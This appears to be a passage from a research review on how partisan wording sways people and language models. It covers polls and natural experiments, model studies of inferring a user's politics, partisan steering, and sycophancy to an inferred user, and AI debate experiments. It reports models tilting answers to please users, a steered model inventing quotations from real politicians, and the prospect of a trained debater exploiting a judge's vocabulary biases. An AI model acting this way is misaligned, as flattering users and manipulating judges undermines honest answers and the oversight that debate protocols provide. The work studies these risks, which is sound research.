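The Democrats' answers are the most informative part of the Ipsos poll. Their support for repeal was 20 points higher when the question said "death tax", well beyond the margin of error of about 11 points for a group of that size. NPR's *We asked people what they know about taxes* observed that the phrase could be helping opponents of the tax win people over from the other party. A frame or a misunderstanding would produce this increase, whereas an identity signal would have lowered support, because Democrats would have heard the phrase as Republican talk and reacted against it. But the words came from a pollster, so Democrats had no Republican speaker to distrust.

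Support among Republicans could not rise as much, since 81 percent already wanted to abolish the "estate tax". Calling it the "death tax" may have made them feel more strongly, as 46 percent agreed strongly with abolishing it under that name, compared with 37 percent for the "estate tax". That would fit Ian Shapiro's view that the phrase mattered most to activists, but with only about 170 Republicans in each half, the difference could be due to chance.

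### An unpopular tax under any name

Polls suggest that the inheritance tax was already unpopular before 2002, when the phrase "death tax" began to appear regularly in the New York Times, contrary to the story that people liked the tax until Republicans renamed it. *Death tax, where is thy sting?* (2014), a blog post, collects polls from before that year. In 2000, 71 percent of respondents favoured eliminating the "inheritance tax". In 1984, pollsters listed eight taxes that the government might raise to reduce the deficit and asked people for their first and second choices. Only 6 percent picked gift or inheritance taxes.

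Bartels traces the dislike back much further. In 1935, during the Great Depression, Fortune magazine asked how much money one person should be allowed to inherit, and 52 percent of respondents said there should be no limit. In the mid-1970s, the political scientist Jennifer Hochschild interviewed people in New Haven, Connecticut, who were furious that the very rich did not pay their fair share of taxes, but very few of them accepted inheritance taxes. In the 2002 survey, 64 percent favoured repeal even among lower-income people who worried about inequality, wanted more government spending and thought the rich paid too little.

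Bartels concludes that the real mystery is why the tax lasted so long, and he thinks it lasted because Democrats in Congress protected it. The tax was already unpopular, so Luntz's phrase could not have turned the public against it, though it may have helped the campaign in other ways.

The facts given in a poll question seem to matter at least as much as the name used for the tax. Two of the older polls, both from 1997, used the name "inheritance tax". In one, which described a tax of up to 55 percent on money, farms and businesses, 70 percent favoured phasing it out. In the other, which asked whether to reduce the tax "on estates worth $600,000 or more", 43 percent favoured a reduction and 44 percent opposed it.

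*Stories or Science?* (Sides 2016) tested the effect of facts in two survey experiments. Correct information about who might have to pay the estate tax increased support for it, and seemed no less persuasive than arguments about values such as equality or fairness. The effect was concentrated among lower-income conservatives and Republicans. In the 2003 survey, more than half of respondents wrongly thought that most families had to pay the tax.

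### A news agency drops "illegal immigrant"

A newspaper can repeat a word for years, while a survey question exposes people to it for only a few seconds. The Associated Press (AP) supplies stories to news outlets across the United States, many of which publish them with few changes. When the AP abruptly banned "illegal immigrant" in April 2013, readers of papers that relied on it stopped seeing a phrase that other readers still saw. *Persuasion through Slanted Language* (Djourelova, 2023) uses the ban as a natural experiment, in which an outside event does roughly what an experimenter would have done.

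Djourelova first checked how the AP's stories about immigrants changed between 2009 and 2017. The phrase almost disappeared, according to the American Economic Association's *The power of word choice* (2023), mainly because writers stopped referring directly to people's legal status. The amount and tone of immigration coverage stayed the same, as did its slant, which she measured with a version of Gentzkow and Shapiro's method.

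Next she estimated how much each news outlet depended on the AP. She counted the articles about immigrants that credited the agency and used a program to find uncredited copies. The program flagged an article if more than half of its opening text matched an AP dispatch from the day before.

Before the ban, an average of 30 percent of daily newspaper articles that mentioned immigrants used "illegal immigrant", compared with 16 percent afterwards. Some of this decline might have happened without the ban. *Media persuasion through slanted language*, an earlier version of the study, found that articles with the phrase fell by 28 percent in outlets that relied on AP copy, relative to those that did not. According to the American Economic Association's summary, the decline was greater at left-leaning outlets.

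For readers' opinions, Djourelova used a large election survey, with 192,072 respondents in 2,143 counties in her main analysis. She compared counties whose newspapers relied heavily on the AP with counties whose newspapers relied on it less. In its simplest form, the calculation is

effect = (change in opinion in AP-reliant counties) − (change in opinion in other counties)

where each change runs from before the ban to after it. Permanent differences between the counties cancel out, and so do national events that affect all counties equally.

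After the ban, support for more border security fell by 0.8 percentage points more in a county whose reliance on the AP was one standard deviation higher. The standard errors imply a range of roughly 0.3 to 1.3 points. Among all respondents, 55 percent wanted more border security, and the 0.8-point difference is about 2 percent of the gap between Republicans and Democrats.

Several checks support the result. AP-reliant counties had not been diverging from other counties before the ban, and the difference became clear in 2014. Reliance on Reuters, a rival agency that did not change its language until 2014, had no such effect. The AP's ban also did not affect views on nine other subjects, including abortion, gay marriage and military intervention.

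Opinions on letting police question suspected unauthorised immigrants and on fining their employers shifted in a similar way, but the yearly estimates show no clear change in support for granting immigrants legal status. Djourelova also found no significant effect on how people voted.

This study avoids one weakness of the "death tax" polls. Those polls put the tax's name in the question, so the two halves of the sample may have thought they were judging different taxes. In this study, the newspapers' wording changed while the survey's question about border security stayed nearly the same.

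### A small effect from a small change

The 0.8-point effect came from a small change in wording. Djourelova's estimates imply that in a county with one standard deviation more reliance on the AP, the phrase "illegal immigrant" disappeared from only about two more articles in every hundred that mentioned immigrants. At that rate, removing it from ten in every hundred would lower support for border security by about 4.5 points.

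That seems like a large effect for a two-word phrase. The calculation assumes that the ban affected people only by changing how often the phrase appeared in their local newspapers, but broadcasters also use AP copy, so people in the same counties may have heard the new wording on local radio or television. The 0.8-point figure is therefore safer than any estimate of the effect per article.

### Could readers have been judging the source?

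The AP's own identity probably did not influence readers, because the agency serves outlets of every political leaning and many readers would not have known that it wrote the story. Even when an article's opening was almost identical to an AP dispatch, outlets credited the agency at most 60 percent of the time.

Readers could have been judging the local newspaper instead. Djourelova compared newspapers' language on immigration with bias ratings from visitors to Mondo Times, a website about news media. Papers that sounded more like congressional Republicans tended to get more conservative ratings, even when she left "illegal immigrant" out of the calculation. Most of these ratings came from a single visitor, and the visitors may have been reacting to other things about the papers. Still, vocabulary could affect which side a newspaper seems to be on.

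However, the opinion data do not seem to reflect readers' judgements about a newspaper's politics. If a newspaper seemed more liberal without the phrase, Republicans should have trusted it less and Democrats more. But the people who changed their minds were mostly moderates, especially those with little exposure to immigrants. A change in trust should also have affected how readers responded to the newspaper's coverage of other issues, but their views on those issues did not change.

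Framing is a better explanation. Readers who no longer saw immigrants described as illegal may have thought less about enforcement. But the AP often removed the reference to legal status without replacing it, so readers also received less information, and Djourelova's data cannot separate the two explanations.

### Calling a policy "socialist"

"Socialist" has far stronger associations than the name of a tax, and Donald Trump's 2020 campaign relied on it to attack Democrats. *Viewed from Different Engels?* (Ozer, Sullivan and Van, 2021) tests whether the label reduces support for popular policies.

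Their first study surveyed 800 Americans. Half read that Social Security, welfare and free college are popular in many socialist countries, and the other half read that these policies are popular in many capitalist countries. Everyone then rated their support for the policies from 1 to 7. People with neutral views of the two systems averaged about 5.3 with either label. The estimated effect of "socialist" was −0.03 points, with a margin of about 0.2 in either direction. People who disliked socialism did not react to the label significantly more than people who liked it.

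Socialism meant very different things to people who liked it and people who disliked it. When asked for examples of socialist countries, those who disliked socialism were more likely to name countries such as Russia, China or Venezuela. Those who liked it named fewer hostile countries and somewhat more Nordic ones, and tended to rate Russia, Venezuela and North Korea as more capitalist than socialist.

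The second study used the label as an attack. A separate group of 530 people read an invented news article criticising the US government's Covid-19 stimulus bill. One version blamed the bill's failings on socialism, and the other replaced "socialism" with "capitalism" throughout. The table shows the estimated share of people at each end of the scale who thought the article portrayed the system fairly.

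| Reader's view | Fair when it blamed socialism | Fair when it blamed capitalism |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly prefers socialism | 18% | 82% |
| Strongly prefers capitalism | 50% | 33% |

The label again had little effect on policy opinions. Whichever system the article blamed, Republicans approved of the government's response more than Democrats did, probably because a Republican was president.

Neither study included a version without a label. Ozer and colleagues chose "capitalist" as the comparison because they expected it to push people in the opposite direction and make any effect easier to see. A more serious weakness of the second study is that it measured approval of the government's whole response to the virus, so someone could have turned against the stimulus bill without changing their answer.

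People reacted strongly to the criticism even though their policy opinions stayed the same. This matters for an AI debate because a judge decides which debater argued better, so a label might win votes without changing anyone's mind about the policy. But the fairness ratings are only weak evidence of that, because readers of the two versions were judging claims about two different economic systems and could reasonably accept one and reject the other. The label also described the policy and not the writer, so the study provides little evidence about identity signals.

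### Racial appeals, hidden and open

Coded language about race may influence opinion in a different way. Researchers usually look for *priming*, in which an appeal makes people's existing racial attitudes count for more when they judge a candidate or policy. They check whether those attitudes predict choices more strongly after people hear the appeal.

The political scientist Tali Mendelberg argued in *The Race Card* (2001) that implicit racial appeals work only while listeners fail to notice the racial content. Many white Americans resent black Americans to some degree but also believe in racial equality. An implicit appeal stirs the resentment without making them think about race, while an explicit one reminds them of their belief in equality, so they reject it.

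Mendelberg's main example was the 1988 presidential election. George H. W. Bush's campaign attacked Michael Dukakis, the governor of Massachusetts, over William Horton, a black prisoner who had raped a white woman while on leave from a Massachusetts prison. At first, few people publicly discussed the attack as a racial appeal. She found that racial resentment became a weaker predictor of white voters' support for Bush after the civil rights leader Jesse Jackson called the attack a racial appeal. Her experiments also suggested that implicit appeals primed racial attitudes more than explicit ones did.

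Gregory Huber and John Lapinski challenged Mendelberg's theory in *The "Race Card" Revisited* (2006), using two experiments with more than 6,300 participants. People tended to reject explicit appeals, as she had predicted, but implicit appeals were no better than explicit ones at priming racial resentment. Responses depended on education, and Huber and Lapinski concluded that the theory's assumptions held for different groups of people, so the full theory described neither group. Mendelberg disputed their conclusions in a reply.

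Attitudes to open racial appeals also seemed to have changed by 2018, when Nicholas Valentino, Fabian Neuner and Matthew Vandenbroek published *The Changing Norms of Racial Political Rhetoric and the End of Racial Priming*. In four nationally representative survey experiments, they found that racial attitudes strongly influenced opinions whether the message was implicit or explicit. Many people recognised racially hostile content but were no longer angered or disturbed by it.

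The coded version was more effective than the plain one in Mendelberg's work, but not in the larger and later experiments. If listeners also respond to open appeals, a debater who tries to defeat coded language by pointing it out may change very little. An AI debater's use of a party's vocabulary may work differently, since a phrase recognised as partisan does not usually violate a moral principle.

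Some language acquires a racial association without mentioning race. Bonikowski and Zhang, in *Populism as Dog-Whistle Politics*, gave Americans one of three texts based on real political speeches: a morally neutral argument, an attack on political elites or a criticism of immigration. People who read the attack on elites felt less warmly towards immigrants, African Americans, Latinos and Asian Americans than those who read the neutral argument. Only some of these effects differed significantly between supporters of different parties.

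In a second experiment, the text attacked business leaders instead and had no such effect on feelings towards minorities. Bonikowski and Zhang think listeners have learned to connect attacks on political elites with hostility to minorities because right-wing politicians so often combine the two. The results are some evidence that words can work by association, a possibility that Khoo's theory of code words had left open. But the texts differed in their arguments as well as their vocabulary, so the results are more about a kind of message than about word choice.

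### Religious code

Religious phrases such as Bush's "wonder-working power" are closer to the original idea of a dog whistle, because outsiders often miss them. Bonikowski and Zhang summarise experiments by Bethany Albertson (2015), and by Brian Calfano and Paul Djupe (2009), in which subtle religious language attracted support from devout voters while people without strong religious beliefs mostly did not notice it. They observe that minorities, by contrast, usually understand the racial code that targets them.

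The advantage of religious code over a plain statement of faith is that it doesn't put off secular voters who don't recognize it. Devout voters don't necessarily prefer it to a plain statement.

Clara Wilkins, Rosemary Al-Kire and other psychologists at the University of Washington tested a more ambiguous signal, a politician's complaint of bias against Christians. UW News, the university's news service, reports that both white and black Christians took it as a sign that the politician cared about bias against white people and would fight for them. Both groups also found the politician less offensive than one who complained openly about anti-white bias.

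The coded version therefore sounded less offensive than the plain one, even though both groups understood the message. Black Christians still thought the politician would be less likely to fight for black people, but white Christians did not draw that conclusion. Out-group listeners also recognised the coded version, so it was far from a covert signal in the sense used here, and its advantage came from sounding more acceptable.

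Wilkins and Al-Kire stress that they studied what people hear, not what politicians intend. Bias against Christians and bias against white people are different, so the study did not test two names for the same thing. The reported results concern impressions of the politician, which may not translate into votes.

### Framing, identity or neither

The results differ in what they can show about the cause of an effect.

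| Evidence | What it supports | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Death tax" in the 2017 poll | Framing, or a misunderstanding | Democrats moved towards the Republican position |
| The AP's ban | Framing, or missing information | Mostly moderates moved, and only on immigration |
| Claims of anti-Christian bias | Identity, for impressions of the speaker | People changed their view of whom the politician would fight for |
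| "Death tax" in the 2002 survey | Cannot distinguish | The difference could be due to chance |
| The "socialist" label | Cannot distinguish | It described the policy, and policy support did not change |
| Racial appeals | Cannot distinguish | Priming does not reveal what listeners thought of the speaker |
| Religious code | Cannot distinguish, though identity is likely | Devout voters may have liked the message or the person |

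Racial appeals are hard to classify because two reactions to them produce the same data. A resentful voter who hears a candidate talk about inner-city crime might support a tougher policy because the words made him think about race. Or he might decide that the candidate shares his resentment, and so trust the candidate's judgement on crime. Either way, racial attitudes would predict his choice more strongly. Researchers could learn more by asking voters whose side they think the candidate is on, as the University of Washington team did, and then checking whether the answer accounts for the change in support.

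## Language models: reading politics from words and reacting to partisan terms

To tailor its vocabulary to a judge, an AI debater has to infer the judge's politics and then write the way people with those politics write. If the judge is also a language model, the result depends on how that model reacts to partisan terms. Researchers have mostly tested these abilities one at a time and outside debates, and a model that is good at one may be poor at another.

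### Guessing a writer's party

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, tested whether models can infer a writer's party from ordinary posts. They took 22,265 arguments by 3,511 self-identified Republicans and Democrats on Debate.org, a website where two users argue over a proposition. Reddit users don't state a party, so the researchers picked about 1,000 well-received commenters from each of two partisan forums, r/Conservative and r/democrats, and labelled them by forum. They then collected these users' comments in other forums and combined each person's comments in a given forum into one text.

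GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B read one text at a time. For each, they had to name the writer's party and rate their confidence from 1 to 5.

Lee and colleagues scored the guesses with *F1*, which combines two kinds of success. Precision is the share of texts labelled Republican that Republicans really wrote. Recall is the share of Republicans' texts that the model labelled Republican. The formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

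Suppose each party wrote 100 texts and the model labels 80 of the 200 texts Republican, 60 of them correctly. For the Republican label, precision is 0.75, recall is 0.60 and F1 is 0.67. F1 for the Democratic label is 0.73, so the average is 0.70. Accuracy is also 70 percent, because the model labels 140 of the 200 texts correctly. When each party has the same number of texts, the averaged F1 is usually close to accuracy, and random guessing scores about 0.5.

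The table gives GPT-4o's scores. The scores for guesses about a whole person come from a majority vote among the texts on which the model was most confident, which was usually the best method.

| What GPT-4o judged | Debate.org | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| One text on any topic | 0.647 | 0.624 |
| One text on a non-political topic | 0.619 | 0.606 |
| One person, from non-political texts | 0.685 | 0.799 |
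| One person, from political texts | 0.750 | 0.829 |

Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.619 on single texts from Debate.org and 0.534 on those from Reddit. The best of the older programs, trained on labelled posts, scored about 0.61 on Debate.org and about 0.58 on Reddit.

Language models identify a person's politics better from a collection of texts than from a single one, and much of the improvement comes from having more to read. In one comparison on Debate.org, taking a majority vote across each person's texts raised GPT-4o's score from 0.647 to 0.674, and weighting the votes by confidence raised it to 0.692. The Reddit users supplied an average of about 23 texts each. A debate judge may supply far less, perhaps only a question and a verdict.

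GPT-4o's guesses were more reliable when it was more confident. Its least confident guesses were close to chance, while its most confident ones scored above 0.8. A debater with this ability could use partisan wording only with judges whose politics seem clear, and neutral wording with everyone else.

Both models date from 2024 and are well behind the best models of late 2026, so these scores probably understate what a current debater could infer from the same posts.

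The human readers in the study were right more often than the models, but their task was easier. Five of the researchers read 50 comments and named the correct party 85 percent of the time on average, or 92 percent by majority vote. They read comments from the two partisan forums and saw the title of the post under discussion, while the models saw only what people had written elsewhere. Lee and colleagues ran the test to check their party labels, not to compare people with models.

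### Words that gave writers away

Some topics revealed a person's politics much more than others. On Debate.org, GPT-4o scored 0.742 using a person's arguments about religion, nearly as high as for politics, and 0.698 for science. It scored lower for sports, music, fashion and films.

To find which words signaled political leaning, Lee and colleagues averaged GPT-4o's confidence over all the texts that contained a given word. Average confidence was low for "car" and "space". It was high for "Tesla" in discussions of cars, "boomer" in discussions of entertainment and "Taylor Swift" in discussions of music, and the model guessed more accurately when such words appeared.

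Not all of these words are partisan phrases. Democrats used "Taylor Swift" and "Rivian", the name of an electric car maker, much more than Republicans did, but both parties used "abortion" and "minimum wage" about equally. For the latter two, the model must have relied on what the writer said about the subject. This hardly matters to a debater trying to identify a judge, who can use any clue, but it makes the study weak evidence that models can read party from wording alone. A stricter test would give models the synonym pairs, such as "kinds" and "types", that Sloman and colleagues gave to human readers.

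The writers' politics were also easier to infer from their words than most people's would be, because the writers had either declared a party or won approval in a partisan forum.

Models make assumptions about the person asking a question even when they have no clue to that person's politics. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models 30 highly partisan survey questions and asked which answer the person asking wanted to hear. With no information about that person, the models chose the answer that Democrats prefer 75 percent of the time. They chose it 87 percent of the time when the person claimed to be a progressive Democrat and 19 percent when the person claimed to be a conservative Republican. In a separate test, 94 percent of the models' descriptions of the unknown person mentioned a researcher, pollster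 or academic.

Törnberg and Schimmel acknowledge that a model's account of its assumptions may not match what drives its answers. Still, a debater given no information about its judge might write for a liberal academic by default.

### A partisan direction inside a model

After identifying a judge, a debater also has to produce the right words. Research on the internals of Llama 3.1 8B suggests that even a small model has learned much of what it needs to do this.

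The model processes text in 32 layers. At each layer, it represents the text so far as a list of 4,096 numbers, which researchers treat as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. A *direction* in that space is another list of 4,096 numbers, used as weights. Multiplying each number in the representation by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how far the text lies along that direction.

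Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, looked for a direction in the model's activations that separates the two parties. Tam ran 190,491 tweets by members of Congress through the model and trained a simple classifier on each layer's activations to predict the author's party. The parties were poorly separated in the earliest layers, but by layer 14 the separation was strong and stable. At layer 18, a randomly chosen Republican tweet scored higher along the direction than a randomly chosen Democratic one about 94 percent of the time.

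When Tam asked the model directly which party had written a tweet, it was right 64.4 percent of the time. Tam takes the gap between this figure and the classifier's score as a sign that the model contains more partisan information than its answers show. But some of the gap exists because the classifier was trained on labelled tweets, while the model answered without such training. The classifier's score also measures how well it ranked pairs of tweets, which is easier than labelling every tweet, including those with no political content.

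Tam then changed the numbers at layer 18 while the model was writing. If *h* is the list of numbers and *w* is the partisan direction, scaled to length one, then

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *w*)*w*

removes the partisan component. Adding a multiple of *w* pushes the text towards one party, and subtracting it pushes the text towards the other. Tam used pushes of 15 to 30 percent of the overall size of *h* and had the model complete 150 openings. The table describes four of the results.

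| Opening | Pushed towards Democrats | Pushed towards Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| "Medicare for All would" | Praises "comprehensive health insurance coverage" | Predicts "a nightmare for taxpayers" |
| "Raising the minimum wage to $15 would" | Cites the Economic Policy Institute on benefits to workers | Cites the Cato Institute on costs to families |
| "Bernie Sanders represents" | Calls him "a champion of the working class" | Places him on "the radical left" |
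| "Repealing Obamacare would" | Quotes Democratic senator Harry Reid against repeal | Cites medical associations against repeal |

The texts in each of the first two pairs have opposite conclusions, so they differ in opinion as much as in vocabulary. The Obamacare pair is closer to what a debater with an assigned answer would need, because both texts oppose repeal. But they appeal to different authorities, and a reader could take that choice as a sign of the writer's politics even if the text contained no partisan phrase.

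When steered, the model also invented statements and attributed them to real politicians and commentators, usually ones from the appropriate side. Unlike the phrase "death tax", a made-up quotation is a false claim that an opponent can refute.

The method did not always work as intended. When pushed towards the Republicans, the model completed "Packing the Supreme Court would be" with "a power grab by Trump", followed by an argument that Congress had changed the number of justices before. Removing the partisan component did not reliably produce neutral text either. The model continued "Medicare for All would" with a warning about "physician autonomy". Tam gives examples of the effects but does not count how often each occurred.

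The same pushes changed some answers to nonpolitical questions. Answers about where to move in the United States named Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle under the Democratic push, and Oklahoma City, Omaha and other affordable cities under the Republican push. Advice on cars and home energy did not change in any clear partisan way.

Tam concludes that the model adapts its output to a user's inferred party, but the steering experiments did not vary the user. Tam produced the change by steering the model, whereas a debater would have to learn in training to produce a similar change itself. The experiments also cover only one small model, and larger ones may represent partisanship differently.

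### A model's default vocabulary

An AI debater's choice of words may suggest a political side even without any intent to signal one. In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, David Rozado compared the writing of chat models with speech in Congress. He used a list of 2,000 partisan two-word phrases from 2010 to 2022, half from each party, chosen with the same statistic that Gentzkow and Shapiro had used for newspapers. Twenty chat models wrote policy recommendations on 27 topics and commented on 290 public figures.

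Rozado then measured how far each model's use of the phrases was from each party's, using the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*. This is zero when two sources use a set of phrases in identical proportions, and grows as the proportions differ. Each model's score was

score = divergence from Democrats − divergence from Republicans

so a negative score means that the model's phrasing is closer to that of Democrats. All the chat models had negative scores. Six base models, which had not gone through the further training that turns a model into a chatbot, leaned the same way but much less.

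One possible reason for this pattern, Rozado suggests, is that Democratic phrases like "health insurance" are more common in everyday English than Republican ones like "fiscal year". In support of this, an experimental model trained on right-wing text used only slightly more Republican phrases than Democratic ones.

The models' opinions are another possible cause. In a separate test, GPT-4o mini classified most of the chat models' policy recommendations as left-leaning. A model that recommends stricter gun laws is likely to write "gun violence" in any style. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the models' recommendations from their wording. It also covers only models from 2024 and earlier, so newer ones may differ.

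If Republican judges hear a model's ordinary prose as Democratic, the model could lose some of their trust without trying to signal anything. This default style also makes deliberate signalling harder to detect, because Democratic phrases in a debate transcript are weak evidence of it unless the same model, arguing for the same answer, uses fewer of them for a Republican judge.

### Do models adopt an audience's words?

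Chat models readily repeat the words of the person they are talking to. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, measured this in 5,000 English conversations between people and ChatGPT. For each of 100 common nouns, the measure is

P(reply contains the noun, given that the message did) − P(reply contains the noun)

A user's choice of noun raised the chance that ChatGPT would use the same noun in its reply by an average of 44 percentage points (0.442). Users repeated ChatGPT's nouns much less (0.141 on average), about as much as people repeat one another's.

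Blevins used only nouns that have synonyms, so that each one would reflect a choice of word. Even so, a reply to a question about cars will often contain "car" because it stays on the topic. The conversations involved the older models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the nouns were not political.

Such copying would not necessarily favor either debater. If the judge's question mentions the "death tax", both debaters will probably repeat the phrase. A debater gains an edge only by choosing partisan words that the judge hasn't used.

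Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, came closer to testing this. They gave ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, a user's views on guns, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination. The views were either typically Republican or typically Democratic, but no party was named. They supplied the views through the user's custom instructions or ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats, then asked eight broader questions, such as how to improve America.

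The answers differed in content and wording. "Economy" and "local" appeared more often in answers to the Republican user, and "democracy" and "global" in answers to the Democratic one. Asked about the world's biggest problems, ChatGPT wrote of wars "creating refugees" for the Democratic user and of "displacement" for the Republican one.

However, the word counts provide little evidence of a consistent Republican or Democratic vocabulary. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu measured the overlap between two answers as the number of distinct words in both, divided by the number in either. ChatGPT's answers to the Republican user under the two methods overlapped by 0.23 on average. Its answers to the Republican and Democratic users overlapped by 0.24 under either method, so answers to the same Republican user were no more alike than answers to users from different parties. Most questions were asked only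 once in each condition, so some of the differences in wording may be random.

Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, scored the political slant of comments on Reddit's largest political forum by their use of phrases from the 2021 *Congressional Record*. They estimated which comments people had written with AI help, using signs such as length and how predictable the text was. These comments moved from the writer's usual slant towards the slant of the post they answered, whether that post came from a political ally or an opponent.

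That looks like a model adopting its audience's vocabulary, but a comment that agrees with a post will share some of its phrases anyway. The data can't separate a change in wording from a change in position, and nobody knows for certain which comments involved AI.

Better controlled experiments show that models change their positions to suit a user. Törnberg and Schimmel put 500 partisan survey questions to their six models. Without information about the person asking, the models gave answers closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70 to 77 percent of the questions. When the person claimed to be a conservative Republican, the share fell to between 14 and 43 percent. When the person claimed to be a progressive Democrat, it rose only to between 85 and 93 percent, partly because it had less room to rise.

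A user's stated party and opinions can have separate effects on a model's answers. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 450 policy dilemmas in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*. Some prompts described the user's political type, such as "Faith and Flag Conservatives", while others gave a first-person opinion with no identity claims and no religious, occupational or regional vocabulary. Models that shifted a lot in response to opinions did not necessarily shift a lot in response to identities. When a prompt contained both, the shift was generally smaller than the sum of the shifts each produced alone.

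A debater with an assigned answer can't please the judge by agreeing with them, so these results may not apply to its choice of words. None of these experiments held a model's position fixed, told it the reader's party, and counted the contested terms it used. That experiment would be simple to run and would show whether a debater chooses vocabulary for its audience without being trained to.

### The same question in different terms

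Contested terms can also change models' answers. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of questions that asked about the same policy in each side's terms. The questions covered ten topics in the United States, Britain and Australia, though not every topic in every country. In one pair about British military aid, the first question used the terms "the Ukrainian government" and "Russia's unprovoked invasion", and the second used "the Kiev regime" and "Russia's special military operation".

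Ten models answered each question five times in each of two formats. In one format, they rated their agreement on a five-point scale. In the other, they wrote up to 50 words, and three other models placed the text on the same scale. The main measure is

shift = average position with one side's terms − average position with the other side's terms

where a positive number means that the model moved towards the side whose terms it had read. The average shift was 0.74 points, nearly a fifth of the distance between the ends of the scale. All ten models moved in this direction in both formats.

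The researchers also counted *reversals*, pairs in which the two answers fell on opposite sides of the neutral midpoint. The table compares the seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with the three closed ones. The average shift for the closed models is calculated from the published results for each model.

| Measure | Open-weight models | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Average shift, in points | 0.88 | 0.41 |
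| Reversals in multiple-choice answers | 24.0% | 7.3% |
| Reversals in written answers | 9.8% | 1.2% |
| Reversals overall | 16.9% | 4.2% |

The figures for written answers depend partly on the models that scored them. When each of the three scoring models was used alone, the reversal rate for open-weight models ranged from 7.8 to 20.5 percent.

Individual models also differed widely, which the averages do not show. Among the closed models, GPT-6 Luna reversed in 20.9 percent of multiple-choice pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reversed in at most 0.9 percent. Someone choosing a model as a judge would learn more from testing that model than from knowing whether it is open or closed. All three closed models ran with step-by-step reasoning turned off, so the results may not hold for models that reason before answering.

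The effect was largest for the war in Gaza (1.10 points) and gun control (1.01), and smallest for immigration (0.28). The immigration terms "illegal" and "undocumented" are among those that readers most easily recognise as partisan, so how partisan a word seems to people may not reliably predict its effect on a model.

### Words as frames or as clues about the user

The paired terms are not strict synonyms, as Macmillan-Scott and colleagues acknowledge. "Unprovoked invasion" contains a claim that "special military operation" does not. A model that agrees less with the second version might still support aid to Ukraine but reject the description of the war. Or it might infer that the user sympathises with Russia and adjust its answer to match that view. Experiments on people have the same difficulty separating content, framing and identity.

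In another part of the study, the researchers told the models about the user and then asked ordinary survey questions without the contested terms. The user's stated ideology had a large effect on the models' answers, while race, gender, age and education had very little. The table gives both effects for five models, based on their multiple-choice answers.

| Model | Shift from contested terms | Gap between liberal and conservative users |
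|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.28 | 1.47 |
| Command A | 1.19 | 0.83 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1.01 | 0.68 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 0.51 | 1.48 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.35 | 0.61 |

The two columns show hardly any relationship between how much a model responded to a stated ideology and how much it responded to contested terms. Qwen, for example, had the largest response to ideology but one of the smallest to terms. If the terms worked mainly by revealing the user's politics, the models that responded most to ideology should also have responded most to the terms. This suggests that the terms work at least partly as frames, although five models are too few to establish it and the two tests used different questions.

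### From answering a question to judging a debate

A model judge that reacts to contested terms in this way would favour debaters whose terms fit their case. "Death tax" would therefore help only a debater arguing for repeal. The same would be true with human readers if the term affected them purely as a frame.

The figures may not apply directly to debates. Each question in the experiment contained only one side's terms, while a debate usually contains both, so their effects might cancel out. Judging a debate is also a different task, because a judge can pick the better argument without changing its own position on the policy.

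The source of the words also matters, because chat training rewards models for pleasing the user, and the contested terms in the experiment came from the user. In a debate they come from the two debaters, and the judge has no particular reason to please either of them. A debate also provides evidence, and in the experiments by Walker and colleagues, extra details reduced the effect of partisan wording on human readers.

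However, the experiment used a fixed set of terms, whereas training would let a debater search for terms that work on a particular judge. A low average reversal rate offers little protection if a few terms are reliably effective. Under the reward that Kenton and colleagues used, gaining one more of the judge's eight votes adds 0.125, and training could reinforce wording that gained even that much.

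Lessons a debater learns from one model judge might not apply to another. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B adopted the positions of users on the left more readily, and still did so after further training on political text from Wikipedia. After training on matched text from Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia from Elon Musk's company xAI, it became relatively more receptive to users on the right, especially the radical right.

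These users stated positions and argued for them, so the result does not isolate the effect of vocabulary. Researchers could test whether wording alone affects a model judge by swapping the contested terms in one debater's speeches from a finished debate, keeping the arguments the same, and checking whether the verdict changes.

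## Experiments with AI debates: how style and prior beliefs affect verdicts

The debate experiments closest to a direct test of partisan wording date from 2025 and 2026. They varied a debater's style, the judge's starting beliefs, what the debaters knew about the judge, or the debaters' party labels, but not the partisan wording itself.

### Changing one side's style

Liu and colleagues had AI models debate four short detective stories with known solutions. In one, a school's star quarterback disappears the day before a big game because his mother has locked him in the TV room to keep him from getting hurt. One debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent character whom many readers had suspected. Each debater presented the facts, argued its case and then answered the other side. The debaters could interpret the evidence differently but could not invent any.

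Each of the four stories had one plain debate and 16 altered ones, for a total of 68 debates. To alter a debate, the researchers rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal in one of four styles and left the other side's speeches unchanged. They made two versions for each combination of style and side. The rewritten side had the right answer in half of the altered debates and the wrong answer in the other half, which let the researchers separate the effect of the style from the effect of being right.

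In all, 369 people each judged one debate, with a 50-cent bonus for picking the real culprit. The altered style shifted verdicts towards the side that used it by 8.6 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval of 2.9 to 14.2. The estimate comes from the model

log odds that the first speaker wins = *α* + *βX*

where *X* is 1 if the first speaker used the altered style, −1 if the second speaker did, and 0 in a plain debate. If *σ* turns log odds back into a probability, then

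shift = ½ [*σ*(*α* + *β*) − *σ*(*α* − *β*)]

The raw results give nearly the same answer, 8.5 points. The first speaker won 67 percent of the time when it had the altered style and 50 percent when its opponent did, and the effect is half of that 17-point gap.

| Style | What the debater did | Shift (points) | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
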